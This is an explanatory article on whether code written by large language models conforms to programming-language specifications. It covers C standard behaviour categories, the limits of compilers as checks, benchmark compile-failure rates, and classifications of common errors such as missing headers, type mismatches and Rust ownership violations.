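# Do Large Language Models Write Code That Conforms to Programming-Language Specifications?

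## What it means for a program to conform to a language specification

Large language models (LLMs) are statistical systems that learn from very large collections of text and produce new text in response to a request, called a prompt. Programmers use them heavily to write code. Every programming language has rules about which texts count as programs and what those programs do when they run. Most languages have a document, called the specification, that sets out these rules. A program conforms to the specification if it follows the rules the specification sets for programs in a stated version of the language.

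Breaking a language's rules can have minor or serious consequences. A compiler, which translates source code into something a machine can run, may reject the program at once, and the programmer loses a minute. Or the compiler may accept the program, which then works for two years but fails when somebody upgrades the compiler. Researchers have looked for both outcomes in code from language models, using parsers (which check only grammar), compilers, tools that monitor a program as it runs, static analysers (which examine code without running it) and direct questions to the model. These methods can give different results for the same program because each checks a different part of the specification.

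### What a specification is and whom it binds

C and C++ have international standards, and a program that follows its language's standard should work with every compiler that follows it too. The standards bodies ISO and IEC have a joint subcommittee for programming languages, SC 22, which is nicknamed the "portability subcommittee", according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22's *SC 22 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The standards change, so whether a program is valid C depends on the edition. The manual of GCC, a free and very widely used compiler, lists editions of the ISO C standard from 1990, 1999, 2011, 2018 and 2024. Programmers call the 2024 edition C23, after the year in which the committee meant to publish it. The next C standard is due in 2028, according to The Shape of Code's *2026 in the programming language standards world* (2026), and in August 2026 the next C++ standard was out for a vote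 among SC 22's 28 voting countries.

Java also has a published specification, though it comes from Oracle and the Java community rather than ISO. Python is specified less precisely. The *Introduction* to its reference manual explains that the manual uses ordinary English for everything except syntax and lexical analysis (the splitting of text into words and symbols), which leaves room for ambiguity. It adds that anyone who rebuilt the language from the manual alone would "probably end up implementing quite a different language". In practice, CPython, the implementation that nearly everyone uses, settles the doubtful cases. Rust is in a similar position, with a reference manual and one dominant compiler, rustc. For languages like these, conforming to the specification is nearly the same as being accepted by the main implementation. The two differ greatly for C, which is why C supplies most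 of the examples below.

A specification binds both the compiler and the programmer. In the C standard, the word "shall" marks a requirement on either an implementation (a compiler together with its standard library) or a program, according to a working draft of C23 (ISO/IEC, 2019). Red Hat's guide *How to categorize C programs by behavior* (2022), by Martin Sebor, quotes the C committee's charter, which calls the standard "a treaty between implementor (sic) and programmer". The compiler must deliver the promised behaviour if the programmer follows the rules, but often has no obligations if the programmer breaks them. The C++ standard formally places requirements only on compilers, but WG21, the C++ committee, phrases many of them in its draft as requirements on programs because they are easier to understand that way.

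### The layers of rules

A conforming program must first follow the language's grammar. The line `int total = 3 + ;` is not valid C in any edition of the standard, because the plus sign must have an operand on its right. A parser can find the mistake without checking the rest of the program.

Grammar belongs to a larger group, the static rules, which a tool can check without running the program. They also cover declared names and types. The line `int total = 3; return totl;` is grammatical, but `totl` has no declaration. Rust adds ownership rules, under which code may read a value from several places or change it from one place, but not both during overlapping periods. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, in *Generative Compilation* (2026), illustrate them with a function of the sort a model might write, which strips a header from a message. Shortened and with other names, the mistake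 looks like this:

```rust
let label = &message[..8];
message.drain(..8);
let urgent = label.contains("URGENT");
```

The first line makes `label` a read-only view of the message's eight-byte header. The second deletes the header from the message, and the third tries to read the header through the view. Each line is fine by itself, but the Rust compiler rejects the combination because the message changes while the view is still in use. Adding `.to_string()` to the first line fixes the error by making `label` a separate copy of the header.

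The next layer is the standard library's interface: which functions exist, which header file declares them, and what arguments they take. A C file that contains `return strlen(s);` without `#include <string.h>` breaks a rule of this layer, even though `strlen` is a real function and the call has the right form. Some library rules restrict the values of arguments. *CC. Undefined Behavior*, a page from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that reproduces a list from the C23 standard, includes using a library function to copy an object onto memory that overlaps it, except where the standard allows this (as it does for `memmove`).

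Whether a program obeys a run-time rule depends on what happens during execution. After `int a[5];`, the statement `a[x] = 0;` obeys the rules only if `x` is between 0 and 4. If a user types in the value of `x`, reading the source code cannot show in advance whether the statement will break them.

These boundaries differ between languages. A misspelt variable is a static error in C, but Python looks up names only at run time, so the mistake can go unnoticed in a function until execution reaches it. An out-of-range index raises an exception that the program can catch in Java or Python, but has no defined result in C.

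### Categories of behaviour and of programs in C

In the early 1980s, the C committee had to write rules for compilers that already behaved differently and for a large body of existing code. According to Red Hat's guide, the committee solved this by letting programs conform to different degrees. Much of that scheme depends on how precisely the standard specifies the result of each construct.

| Category | What the C standard requires of the compiler | Example |
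|---|---|---|
| Unspecified behaviour | Pick one of the permitted possibilities; no need to document which | The order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments |
| Implementation-defined behaviour | Pick one and document the choice | Whether plain `char` can hold negative numbers |
| Undefined behaviour | Nothing | Overflow of a signed integer; writing to `a[42]` in an array of five |
| Extension | Document any feature added to the language, and leave strictly conforming programs unaffected | The binary constant `0b101010` before C23 |

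A valid program may contain unspecified or implementation-defined behaviour. It must run without crashing on every conforming compiler, but its output may differ between compilers. For example, `const char *s = ""; return s == "";` may return 0 or 1, depending on whether the compiler stores the two empty strings in one place or two.

The C standard defines undefined behaviour as behaviour "for which this document imposes no requirements". A program that triggers it may crash, continue with corrupted data or appear to work perfectly. Svoboda argues in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft from the committee's own study group, that much undefined behaviour is deliberate. To define what `a[x] = 0` does when `x` is out of range, the standard would have to require every compiler to insert a check before array accesses, and C's designers valued speed and simplicity more than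 the check. In 2022, Red Hat counted more than 200 cases in the standard's annex. That list is incomplete, because breaking almost any "shall" outside the specially marked sections also produces undefined behaviour.

The standard defines a strictly conforming program as one that uses only features the standard specifies, stays within the minimum limits that every compiler must support, and produces no output that depends on unspecified, implementation-defined or undefined behaviour. The program may still contain such constructs if its output doesn't depend on them. For example, the standard doesn't fix the order of the two increments in `return (++i - ++j);`, but if `i` and `j` are both zero, the result is zero either way, so the program is strictly conforming. A conforming program need only be "acceptable to a conforming implementation", which seems to include any program that some compiler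 accepts. Under the narrower reading in Red Hat's guide, the program must also run successfully, and must do so because the compiler documents the behaviour it relies on rather than by luck.

Neither of the C standard's labels, "strictly conforming" and "conforming", is a good measure of generated code. Most real programs fail the strict test and contain something the standard leaves undefined, often only because they call a function such as `popen`, which is defined in a different standard (POSIX, for Unix-like operating systems). The weaker label applies to almost anything that a compiler's manual covers. It is more informative to ask which rule a program breaks, in which edition of the standard, and whether another document defines the behavior.

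### Why compiling is an imperfect test

Compiling a C program can't fully establish that it conforms, because the C standard requires a compiler to issue a message only when a program violates a syntax rule or a "constraint", a restriction that appears in the text under that heading. The Shape of Code's *C compiler conformance testing* counted 80 constraint clauses in a June 2024 draft and put the number of distinct requirements in them at more than 300. These requirements cover much of the static layer but very little run-time behavior. Even for these violations, the message can be just a warning, because a footnote in the ISO/IEC draft allows a compiler to "successfully translate an invalid program". C++ also has rules whose text states that "no diagnostic is required".

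Compilers also accept extensions to the language standard. GCC accepted binary constants long before they were standard C. GCC's *Binary Constants using the ‘0b’ Prefix* gives the example `i = 0b101010;`, which sets `i` to 42. If a model wrote this line when asked for C17 code, it would be using a feature outside the C17 standard, but GCC would compile the line by default. Clang, the other major open-source C compiler, behaves similarly. According to a file in LLVM's test suite for Clang, the compiler should accept a binary constant without a warning in C23 mode, and should warn that the constant is a C23 extension in C17 mode with the `-pedantic` option.

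An option such as `-std=c90` selects an edition of the C standard but does not make GCC reject everything outside it. According to GCC's *Options Controlling C Dialect*, the option turns off extensions that contradict the 1990 standard and leaves the others on, including the shortened conditional `x ?: y`, which standard C has never had. Adding `-pedantic` makes GCC issue the diagnostics that the standard requires. This option "finds some non-ISO practices, but not all", according to *Options to Request or Suppress Warnings* in the GCC 10.5 manual, so it is not the full conformance check that some users take it for.

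A compiler's rejection of a program is also not quite proof that the program violates the specification. In its default mode, GCC treats `asm` as a keyword, so it rejects a program with a variable called `asm`, although the C standard permits the name. Such cases are rare.

Undefined behaviour is the largest blind spot, since a compiler has no duty to detect it and often could not. Worse, compilers assume that it never happens and optimise accordingly. Svoboda gives the example of a programmer who tries to guard against overflow:

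```c
if (x + 1 > x) {
  x++;
}
```

For a signed `x`, the condition can be false only if `x + 1` overflows, and overflow is undefined. The compiler may therefore treat the condition as always true and delete the test the programmer relied on for protection. This often happens only at higher optimisation settings, so the program can work throughout development and fail after release.

Finally, whether a compiler accepts a program depends on the compiler's version and options. C has forbidden calls to undeclared functions since 1999, yet GCC 13 and earlier only warned about the missing `<string.h>` in the `strlen` example. GCC 14 enforces the same rule by reporting an error and producing no output file. A year later, GCC 15 changed the rules it applies by default, moving from the C17 edition to C23, each with GNU extensions. *gcc-15 switched to C23* (trofi, 2024) gives the example of `enum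 { false = 0 };`, which compiles under `-std=c17` but fails under the new default because `false` has become a keyword. Nunome's table of GCC releases lists earlier changes to the default, from C90 to C11 in version 5 and to C17 in version 8. A study's report that "the code compiled with GCC" is therefore incomplete without the compiler version and the C edition.

A C++ program that calls `std::sort` without including `<algorithm>` may still compile, because standard headers sometimes include other headers for internal use. GCC 14 removed some of these internal inclusions, and programs that had relied on them stopped compiling.

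### Conformance and functional correctness

None of this touches on whether the program does what the user wanted. Suppose the request is for a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and the model writes:

```c
int larger(int a, int b) { return a < b ? a : b; }
```

The function conforms to every edition of the C standard and returns the smaller number. Now suppose the request is for a program that prints 42:

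```c
#include <stdio.h>
int main(void) { int a[5]; a[5] = 42; printf("%d\n", a[5]); }
```

The array's elements are numbered 0 to 4, so the program writes past the end. On many machines it will still print 42, and a test that compares the output with the expected answer will pass.

Researchers who study code generation usually mean the first property, functional correctness, when they call a program correct, and they measure it by running tests. Specialists in language standards often use the word differently. Red Hat's guide, for example, sets design requirements aside and calls a program correct if it is a conforming program that the intended compilers accept. The two properties overlap in practice, because a program that fails to compile passes no tests. Once a program compiles, each property requires separate evidence. Svoboda advises programmers against inferring anything about undefined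 behaviour from tests on one platform, since another compiler may treat the same code differently. Coding standards such as MISRA C restrict a language further than its specification does, so a program can break their rules and still conform to the specification.

### How a model produces code

A model writes a program from left to right as a series of tokens, short fragments of text such as `return` or `(`. At each step, as Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues describe, it takes the prompt and the code so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the text. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. If the model gives token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the token's probability is proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*),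 where *T* is the temperature. A low *T* puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring token, a high *T* spreads it more evenly, and at a setting of zero the software always takes the top token. The result is usually valid code, because most of the public source code that models learn from is valid. But tokens can be combined into any string, and ordinary generation doesn't check the text against the grammar or the compiler, so the finished program is not guaranteed to belong to the language. Small risks also accumulate. If each token had an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of making the program invalid, about one in ten programs of 1,000 tokens would be invalid. Errors can occur even at temperature zero, since the top-scoring token may be the wrong one. In the Rust example above, the text up to `let urgent = label` could still have become a valid program, because `label` might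 have been the start of a longer name. The full stop that follows is a natural choice after a variable, but it makes the program invalid because of a line the model wrote two lines earlier.

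## Benchmarks that compile the output: how often generated code is rejected

The most direct way to measure conformance is to ask a model for many programs, run each one through a compiler and calculate the share rejected, or failure rate. Many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) produce this number as a by-product, because a program has to compile before anyone can test it. In Python and JavaScript, nearly everything compiles. In other languages, the failure rates below for models from 2024 and 2025 range from about one program in a thousand to more than four in ten. Much of this variation comes from differences between models, but the language, the task's difficulty and the amount of help from the testing system also matter.

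### Contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, tested seven models on 1,651 programming-contest problems, each of which asks for a complete program that reads input and prints an answer. Each model wrote five programs per problem in each of four languages, at a temperature of 0.6, under each of two prompting styles. One was a plain request, and the other was a chain-of-thought prompt, which tells the model to reason step by step before it answers. This produced 115,570 programs per language. The compiler rejected 6% of them in Java (6,996), 9% in C++ (9,953), 11% in C (12,304) and 20% in Rust (23,416).

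With the plain prompt, most of the models could also revise a failed program after seeing the error message, and including those revisions in the counts would change what the rates mean. Nogueira and colleagues don't say outright that they left the revisions out, but the numbers fit only if they did. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), an earlier benchmark that covers six of the seven models, gives failure rates for first attempts with the plain prompt. Those rates imply about 11,400 rejected Rust programs, or 49% of the total, as expected if the chain-of-thought prompt accounted for the other half. About 15% of Rust programs still failed to compile after two rounds of revision, so counting revisions would have added at least 7,000 rejections.

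The averages depend heavily on which models they include, as PROBE's first-attempt rates show. In the table, "14B" means that a model has 14 billion parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Model | Python | Java | C++ | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 0% | 2% | 3% | 7% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 0% | 2% | 7% | 3% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 0% | 4% | 11% | 9% | 24% |
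| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B (Alibaba) | 0% | 7% | 11% | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (Alibaba) | 1% | 7% | 13% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 14B (Alibaba) | 1% | 18% | 26% | 25% | 42% |

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 14B did worst in every compiled language. The version of the same size that Alibaba trained for code failed less than half as often in Java, C++ and C, and about two thirds as often in Rust.

Rust was by far the hardest language for the four small models. The two commercial models did at least as well in Rust as in whichever of C and C++ they handled worse, so the 20% average is a poor guide to how a strong model handles Rust. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that small models have seen too little Rust in training to learn its strict rules. This is plausible, but their data can't separate the effect of scarce examples from that of strict rules.

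The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers added later, did better still. It is a larger model that OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. With the plain prompt, at most 102 of its 8,255 C++ programs (1.2%) failed to compile. This is an upper limit because the figure counts errors, and one program can contain several.

Harder problems led to more rejections. The researchers sorted the problems into four levels by the complexity of human-written solutions. From the easiest level to the hardest, the average failure rate across the five languages in the table rose from 2% to 10% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 13% to 39% for Qwen2.5 14B. This fits the earlier point that small risks accumulate over the length of a program, although hard problems also call for less familiar code. Adding a worked example of input and output to the prompt had almost no effect.

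Some of the rejected Java programs may not violate the language specification. Nogueira and colleagues attribute 593 of the 3,611 Java errors under the plain prompt to a missing public class, because they say a standalone Java file needs one to compile. Java's specification has no such rule, so these programs may instead have failed because of how the benchmark names or runs its files.

### LeetCode problems, and the help that LeetCode gives

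Zhang and Kothari (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation*, found much lower rates. They took 944 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, and asked six models to solve each one in five languages. Each model had a single attempt per problem and language, at a temperature of 0.1. The researchers then submitted the programs to LeetCode, which compiled and tested them. These are the percentages that failed to compile:

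| Model and year of release | Python | JavaScript | Java | C++ | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (2024) | 0% | 0% | 3.2% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 3.4% | 7.1% |

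The order of the top four models means little, because only four programs out of 944 separate them in C++, and GPT-4.1's 0.1% in Java is a single program. The gap between these four and the two older, smaller models is more reliable. In C++, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama each had 32 failures, while the other four had 7 to 11.

Every model failed most often in Go. Zhang and Kothari point to the language's youth, its strict syntax and a possible shortage of good Go code to learn from. Go's compiler also rejects programs with unused imports or local variables, which C++ and Java compilers allow. If a model writes `import "sort"` and then sorts the list without using that package, the Go program is invalid.

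The C++ and Java rates are much lower here than in PROBE because the models are mostly larger and had more help. Each prompt contained starter code with the function's name, arguments and return type, so the model only had to fill in the body. According to LeetCode's *What are the environments for the programming languages*, the site also automatically includes most of the standard library headers in C, C++ and Java, so a forgotten `#include` rarely causes a rejection.

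The headers alone could explain most of the difference in C++. In the Nogueira corpus, 532 of the 571 C++ errors that Gemini 2.0 Flash made with the plain prompt were missing imports. Without those errors, its failure rate would have been at most 0.5% instead of 7%. The same calculation for GPT-4.1-mini gives at most 1.8% instead of 3%. Both adjusted rates are close to the 0.7% to 1.2% that Zhang and Kothari found for large models of the same period.

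A programmer whose editor adds headers automatically will care more about the LeetCode rates. But those rates are too low as a measure of conformance, because a missing header still violates the language's rules.

### Why Python comes out near zero

Both studies found almost no rejected Python. This is good evidence that models know Python's grammar, but Python leaves most other checks, including the lookup of names, until run time. Consider this function, which is meant to find the middle value of a list:

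```python
def median(values):
    values.sort()
    if len(values) % 2 == 0:
        return (values[mid - 1] + values[mid]) / 2
    return values[len(values) // 2]
```

`mid` is never defined, but the function returns the right answer for every list with an odd number of elements and raises a `NameError` only when the number is even. JavaScript behaves the same way, while a C++ or Java compiler would reject the equivalent program.

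Some mistakes that count as compile failures in C++ therefore appear as run-time errors in Python, or go unnoticed if no test reaches them. In a sample of crashed programs that the PROBE researchers read, many of the Python failures came from missing imports or from variables used outside their scope. Qwen2.5 14B had a compile failure rate of only 1% in Python, but 17% of its Python test runs ended in a run-time error, compared with 3% in C++. Models also left names undefined in *CodeGolf Bench* (2026), a benchmark of very short programs, where undefined names made up 7.2% of Llama 4 Maverick's errors in Python and 23.6% of its errors in C++, although these are shares of errors rather than failure rates.

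Adding compile-time and run-time errors together makes the comparison between languages fairer but still rough, because run-time errors include mistakes, such as an out-of-range index, that no ordinary compiler would have caught. In Zhang and Kothari's results, the sum removes JavaScript's apparent advantage. With DeepSeek-V3, 4.3% of JavaScript programs had one of these errors, compared with 1.4% of Java programs. Python keeps more of its advantage, with totals from 0.2% for GPT-4.1 to 3.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder. So on these problems, LeetCode's tests could have exposed hidden static errors in at most about 3% of any model's Python programs. LeetCode also imports most Python libraries automatically, which removes one common source of such errors.

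Nogueira and colleagues left Python out of their larger study because the same mistake can fall into different categories in different languages. Another solution is to run a tool such as Pyflakes, which looks for undefined names without executing the program, and count its findings alongside the syntax errors.

### Twelve languages and newer models

Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, gave 24 openly available models identical problems in 12 languages. The problems come from LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new contest problems so that researchers can leave out any that a model might have seen in training. The main results use problems published between February and May 2025 and average ten runs per model. Ivanova and colleagues break down compile errors in charts for individual models instead of giving a table of rates. What they do tabulate is the percentage of programs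 that pass every test:

| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, medium reasoning effort | 71% | 72% | 70% | 70% | 71% | 54% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 74% | 76% | 74% | 57% | 48% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66% | 68% | 68% | 55% | 63% | 62% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64% | 44% | 41% | 12% | 3% | 6% |

These scores still give some evidence of compile failures, because a program that doesn't compile passes no tests and the problems are the same in every language. gpt-oss-120b did as well in Rust as in Python. If Rust's compiler had rejected many of its programs, its Rust score should have dropped, unless the rejections fell mainly on problems it would have got wrong anyway. By contrast, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved nearly two thirds of the problems in Python and almost none in Rust, so it could clearly produce the algorithms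 but not write them as working Rust programs. Ivanova and colleagues describe it as a model without explicit training in multiple programming languages, and they attribute weak scores in Rust and C++ mainly to the difficulty of getting syntax and types right. They also found that in almost every language, including the compiled ones, the most common failure was a program that ran but gave a wrong answer.

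All four models came out within a few months of one another in 2025, so a recent release date does not guarantee good Rust code. Even Qwen3-235B Thinking, the best of the four in Python, scored 26 percentage points lower in Rust.

Multi-LCB also shows why results should be reported with the compiler version. The main text lists GCC 13 and OpenJDK 21, while an appendix lists GCC 14.3 and OpenJDK 8. A Java 8 compiler rejects `var total = 0;`, which has been valid since Java 10. The appendix also lists Scala 2.11.8, released in 2016, so some of the low Scala scores may come from programs that are valid in current Scala but use features the older compiler doesn't support.

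Across these studies, newer models have lower failure rates. On the contest problems, the small models from 2024 failed in 11% to 26% of their C++ programs, the two commercial models in 3% to 7%, and gpt-oss-120b in about 1%. In Zhang and Kothari's study, the 2025 models failed roughly a third as often in C++ as the 2024 models. But most of the newer models in both comparisons are also much larger, and none of these studies tests several generations of one model family with the same compiler and problems, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from size and how much from better training.

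Recently published results can also be out of date. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) tested how well models translate programs from one language to another, and found that compile errors were the most common kind of failure. The best model, Codestral, had a compile-error rate of 13.89%. The benchmark appeared in September 2026, but its models include Mixtral, which dates from December 2023, so its results describe past systems better than current ones.

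First-attempt compile rates for the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find and may not have been published. The benchmarks that cover these models measure task completion instead. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on upgrading real software projects from one version to the next. It reports how many upgrades each model completed (39.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best) and how much of the remaining upgrades it finished. *SWE-Nexus* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scores models by the tasks they resolve in each language.

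One reason for the gap is that these models usually work as agents, which edit files, run the compiler, read its messages and try again. In RoadmapBench, most models took more than 100 turns per task. Access to a compiler removes most syntax errors, as *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) found with weaker models, and the final score doesn't count rejected first attempts. If the trend up to 2025 has continued, fewer than 1% of the short, self-contained C++ and Java programs that the strongest models write probably fail to compile. This is an extrapolation, but it would be easy to test.

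### What compile rates miss

Contest programs fit in one file and need little beyond the standard library. Real projects are much larger. In RoadmapBench, the median reference solution changes about 3,700 lines across 51 files. Code in such a project must agree with declarations in other files, the installed versions of outside libraries and the project's build settings. Contest problems test none of this. In PROBE, failures rise with difficulty, which suggests that first attempts at larger pieces of work fail more often, but contest data can't show by how much.

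Contest benchmarks also count a program as a success whenever the compiler accepts it, even if it doesn't conform. PROBE's prompts specify a language but no edition of its standard, so there is no fixed set of rules to check a program against. Many contest programmers begin their C++ files with `#include <bits/stdc++.h>`, a GCC header that includes the whole standard library but is not part of the C++ standard. A model that does the same would avoid every missing-header error in these benchmarks, but its programs would fail on a compiler that doesn't provide the file. Similarly, GCC accepts `int a[n];` in C++ when the user enters the value of `n`, but this is an extension, and the code would fail on a compiler that doesn't support it.

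A benchmark that only compiles the code also misses undefined behaviour. One of the Rust programs that Nogueira and colleagues examined in PROBE compiled but then crashed, because raising a number to a power gave a result too large for its type. Rust checks for this in debug mode. The equivalent C program would also compile, but signed overflow is undefined in C, so the program would usually continue with a wrong number.

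## Studies that classify the errors: which violations recur

A failure rate measures how often a model breaks a language's rules, but not which rules it breaks, and some errors are harder to fix than others. An editor can add a forgotten header automatically, while a type mismatch may require changes in several places. Researchers have therefore sorted rejected programs by the errors they contain. In compiled languages, most of these errors are missing imports, mismatched types and undeclared names. Syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, seem to be a small minority except with very small models or rarely used languages.

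### How researchers build a taxonomy

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, examined 557 wrong Python solutions from six models released in 2022 and 2023. Two of the researchers debugged 160 of the solutions and drafted a codebook, a list of labels with definitions. Four researchers then separately labelled the same ten programs and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Kappa is (*P* − *P<sub>e</sub>*)/(1 − *P<sub>e</sub>*), where *P* is the observed rate of agreement and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

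The first round scored only 0.37 for labels of an error's cause and 0.32 for labels of its location, because the codebook lacked some of the errors that turned up. After two revisions the scores rose to 0.84 and 0.71, and the two researchers who labelled the remaining programs reached 0.91 on both. The work took about 328 person-hours, or 35 minutes per program. At that pace, one person would need about 15 years to label the 52,669 programs that failed to compile in the contest corpus of Nogueira and colleagues. Compile errors are quicker to label because each comes with a message, but a corpus of that size still needs automated labelling.

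Nogueira and colleagues started from the categories in *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), which manually classified the compile errors in ChatGPT's solutions to LeetCode problems. They removed labels that applied only to LeetCode and added categories for missing imports, Java files without a public class, and two kinds of Rust error. They also removed "syntax error", because it overlapped with more specific labels, and "missing delimiters", because it was too fine-grained. This left 15 categories, including "other".

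Two experts then independently labelled 300 randomly chosen compile errors, 75 from each language. Each expert could assign several labels, because a program can contain several errors. Their agreement was about 0.8 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels both experts chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. Most disagreements came from a few recurring errors that the experts had interpreted differently, and they settled these by discussion.

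The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to label the rest of the corpus from each program and its compiler message. They tested it on the hand-labelled programs, counting an answer as right only if it matched the experts' labels exactly. It was right for 91% of programs in C++, Java and Rust and 84% in C. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse in every language and was right for only 59% of programs in C. GPT-4.1-mini had also written some of the programs, but the compiler messages leave little room for bias towards its own code.

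The classifier was most reliable on common errors. It found at least 95% of the missing imports in each language, but only about half of the 25 programs the experts had labelled "other".

### Which errors dominate in each language

The table shows each main category's share of the errors recorded with the plain prompt. A high share doesn't mean that many programs contain that kind of error.

| Category | C++ | C | Java | Rust |
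|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import or `#include` | 56.6% | 35.5% | 8.1% | 20.5% |
| Mismatched types | 20.3% | 21.9% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| Undeclared variable | 6.1% | 10.4% | 15.7% | 3.8% |
| Undeclared function | 6.8% | 16.8% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Nonexistent field or method | 3.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Missing public class | 0% | 0% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Ownership or lifetime | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
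| Trait or type bound | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 6.1% |
| Other | 1.6% | 2.9% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Number of errors | 6,706 | 6,850 | 3,611 | 12,942 |

Language design explains part of the pattern in the first row. A C or C++ program needs a header even to print a line of text. Java automatically imports `java.lang`, which covers strings, printing and basic mathematics, and `import java.util.*;` supplies most of what else a contest program needs. Rust has a prelude, a set of common names, such as `Vec` for a growable list, that every file can use without an import.

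Nogueira and colleagues argue that models forget fewer imports in Java and Rust for this reason. The counts support this for Java, which had 292 missing imports compared with 3,795 in C++ for the same number of programs. But Rust had 2,656, slightly more than C's 2,432. Missing imports are a small share of Rust's errors only because Rust programs contained so many other errors. Rust's prelude also leaves out names that contest programs often need, such as `HashMap`, so models can still forget to import them.

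### A missing header that some compilers accept

One of GPT-4.1-mini's C++ programs included two headers and then declared two variables:

```cpp
#include <iostream>
#include <bitset>
int main() {
    uint32_t a, b;
}
```

The program failed to compile because it uses `uint32_t`, an unsigned 32-bit integer type, without including `<cstdint>`, the header that declares it. An older compiler might well have accepted the program, because `<iostream>` may itself include `<cstdint>`, which the C++ draft from WG21 allows. GCC's developers removed some of these internal inclusions in version 13, before the similar change in GCC 14, and their porting guide lists `<cstdint>` among the headers that programmers may now have to add. The Ohio Supercomputer Center's *GCC 13 compilation errors due to missing headers* advises users with this problem to add the header or compile with GCC 12.

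The C++ standard requires a file to include a header before it first uses anything the header declares, so a program that fails to do this breaks the rule even if a compiler accepts it. Smith (2012), in *Unrealistic header inclusion checks required*, pointed out that the standard then obliged compilers to report every violation, which they didn't do. The committee resolved the issue in C++14, and the standard no longer requires a diagnostic. A researcher who tested the same programs with GCC 12 would therefore probably record fewer missing imports, although the model's code would be no better.

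The obvious repair, adding `#include <cstdint>`, is also incomplete. GCC suggests it in its error message ("did you forget to '#include <cstdint>'?"), as a user's report in Red Hat Bugzilla, *Can't build CppMicroServices*, shows. The program then compiles because common compilers also provide the short name `uint32_t`, but the standard requires `<cstdint>` to provide only `std::uint32_t`. A program that includes `<stdint.h>` instead can rely on the short name.

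Experienced programmers make the same mistake. According to Mozilla Bugzilla, a file in Firefox used `int32_t` without including the right header. Earlier versions of GCC happened to supply the declaration anyway, so nobody had to fix the file until GCC 13 stopped doing so.

### Mismatched types and undeclared names

A type mismatch occurs when a program combines values in a way the language doesn't allow. Nogueira and colleagues give a Java example in which a model applied the remainder operator `%` to a `BigInteger`, Java's type for whole numbers of any size. In a simpler form:

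```java
BigInteger total = new BigInteger("17");
System.out.println(total % 5);
```

In Java, `%` doesn't work on `BigInteger` values, so the programmer must write `total.mod(BigInteger.valueOf(5))`. In Python, `total % 5` works because ordinary integers have no size limit.

Java's 43% share of type mismatches is less striking than it looks. There were 1,551 of them in Java, 1,497 in C and 1,358 in C++, so the three languages hardly differ, and the share is high in Java because other errors are scarce. Rust is different, with 5,616 type mismatches, about four times as many as C++. One likely reason is that Rust doesn't convert between number types automatically:

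```rust
let count: i32 = 3;
let total: i64 = 10;
println!("{}", total + count);
```

The Rust compiler rejects the sum of a 32-bit and a 64-bit integer. A C compiler would accept the equivalent line and convert the 32-bit integer to the larger type, as the C standard requires. So some of Rust's extra errors come from code that would be valid in C.

The same line shows why annotators disagree. The Rust compiler reports that the types don't match and that `i64` has no operation for adding an `i32`. The second message concerns a trait, Rust's term for a set of operations that a type supports. An annotator could reasonably choose "mismatched types", "trait or type bound" or both.

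Undeclared names often arise when a model forgets where it declared something. In the hand review for PROBE, Nogueira and colleagues found a Java program with this structure, shortened here:

```java
static long product(long x) {
    final int MOD = 1000003;
    return x * x % MOD;
}
static long inverse(long x) { return x % MOD; }
```

`MOD` is defined only inside `product`, so the last line uses an undefined name. Each function would look reasonable to someone who read it alone and assumed `MOD` was global.

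Calls to undeclared functions are more common in C than in the other languages, but their share depends on how the classifier defines its categories. For example, calling `strlen` without `<string.h>` is both an undeclared function and a missing header. C also lacks some standard functions that other languages provide, such as `max(a, b)`, which works in Python and, with the right header and namespace, in C++. A model that learned to call `max` in those languages could easily do the same in C, although the study doesn't measure how often this happens.

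### Rules that only one language has

Ownership and trait errors together make up 23% of Rust's total. These two fragments show one of each:

```rust
let names = vec!["Ada", "Grace"];
let guests = names;
println!("{}", names.len());

let mut scores = vec![2.5, 1.0];
scores.sort();
```

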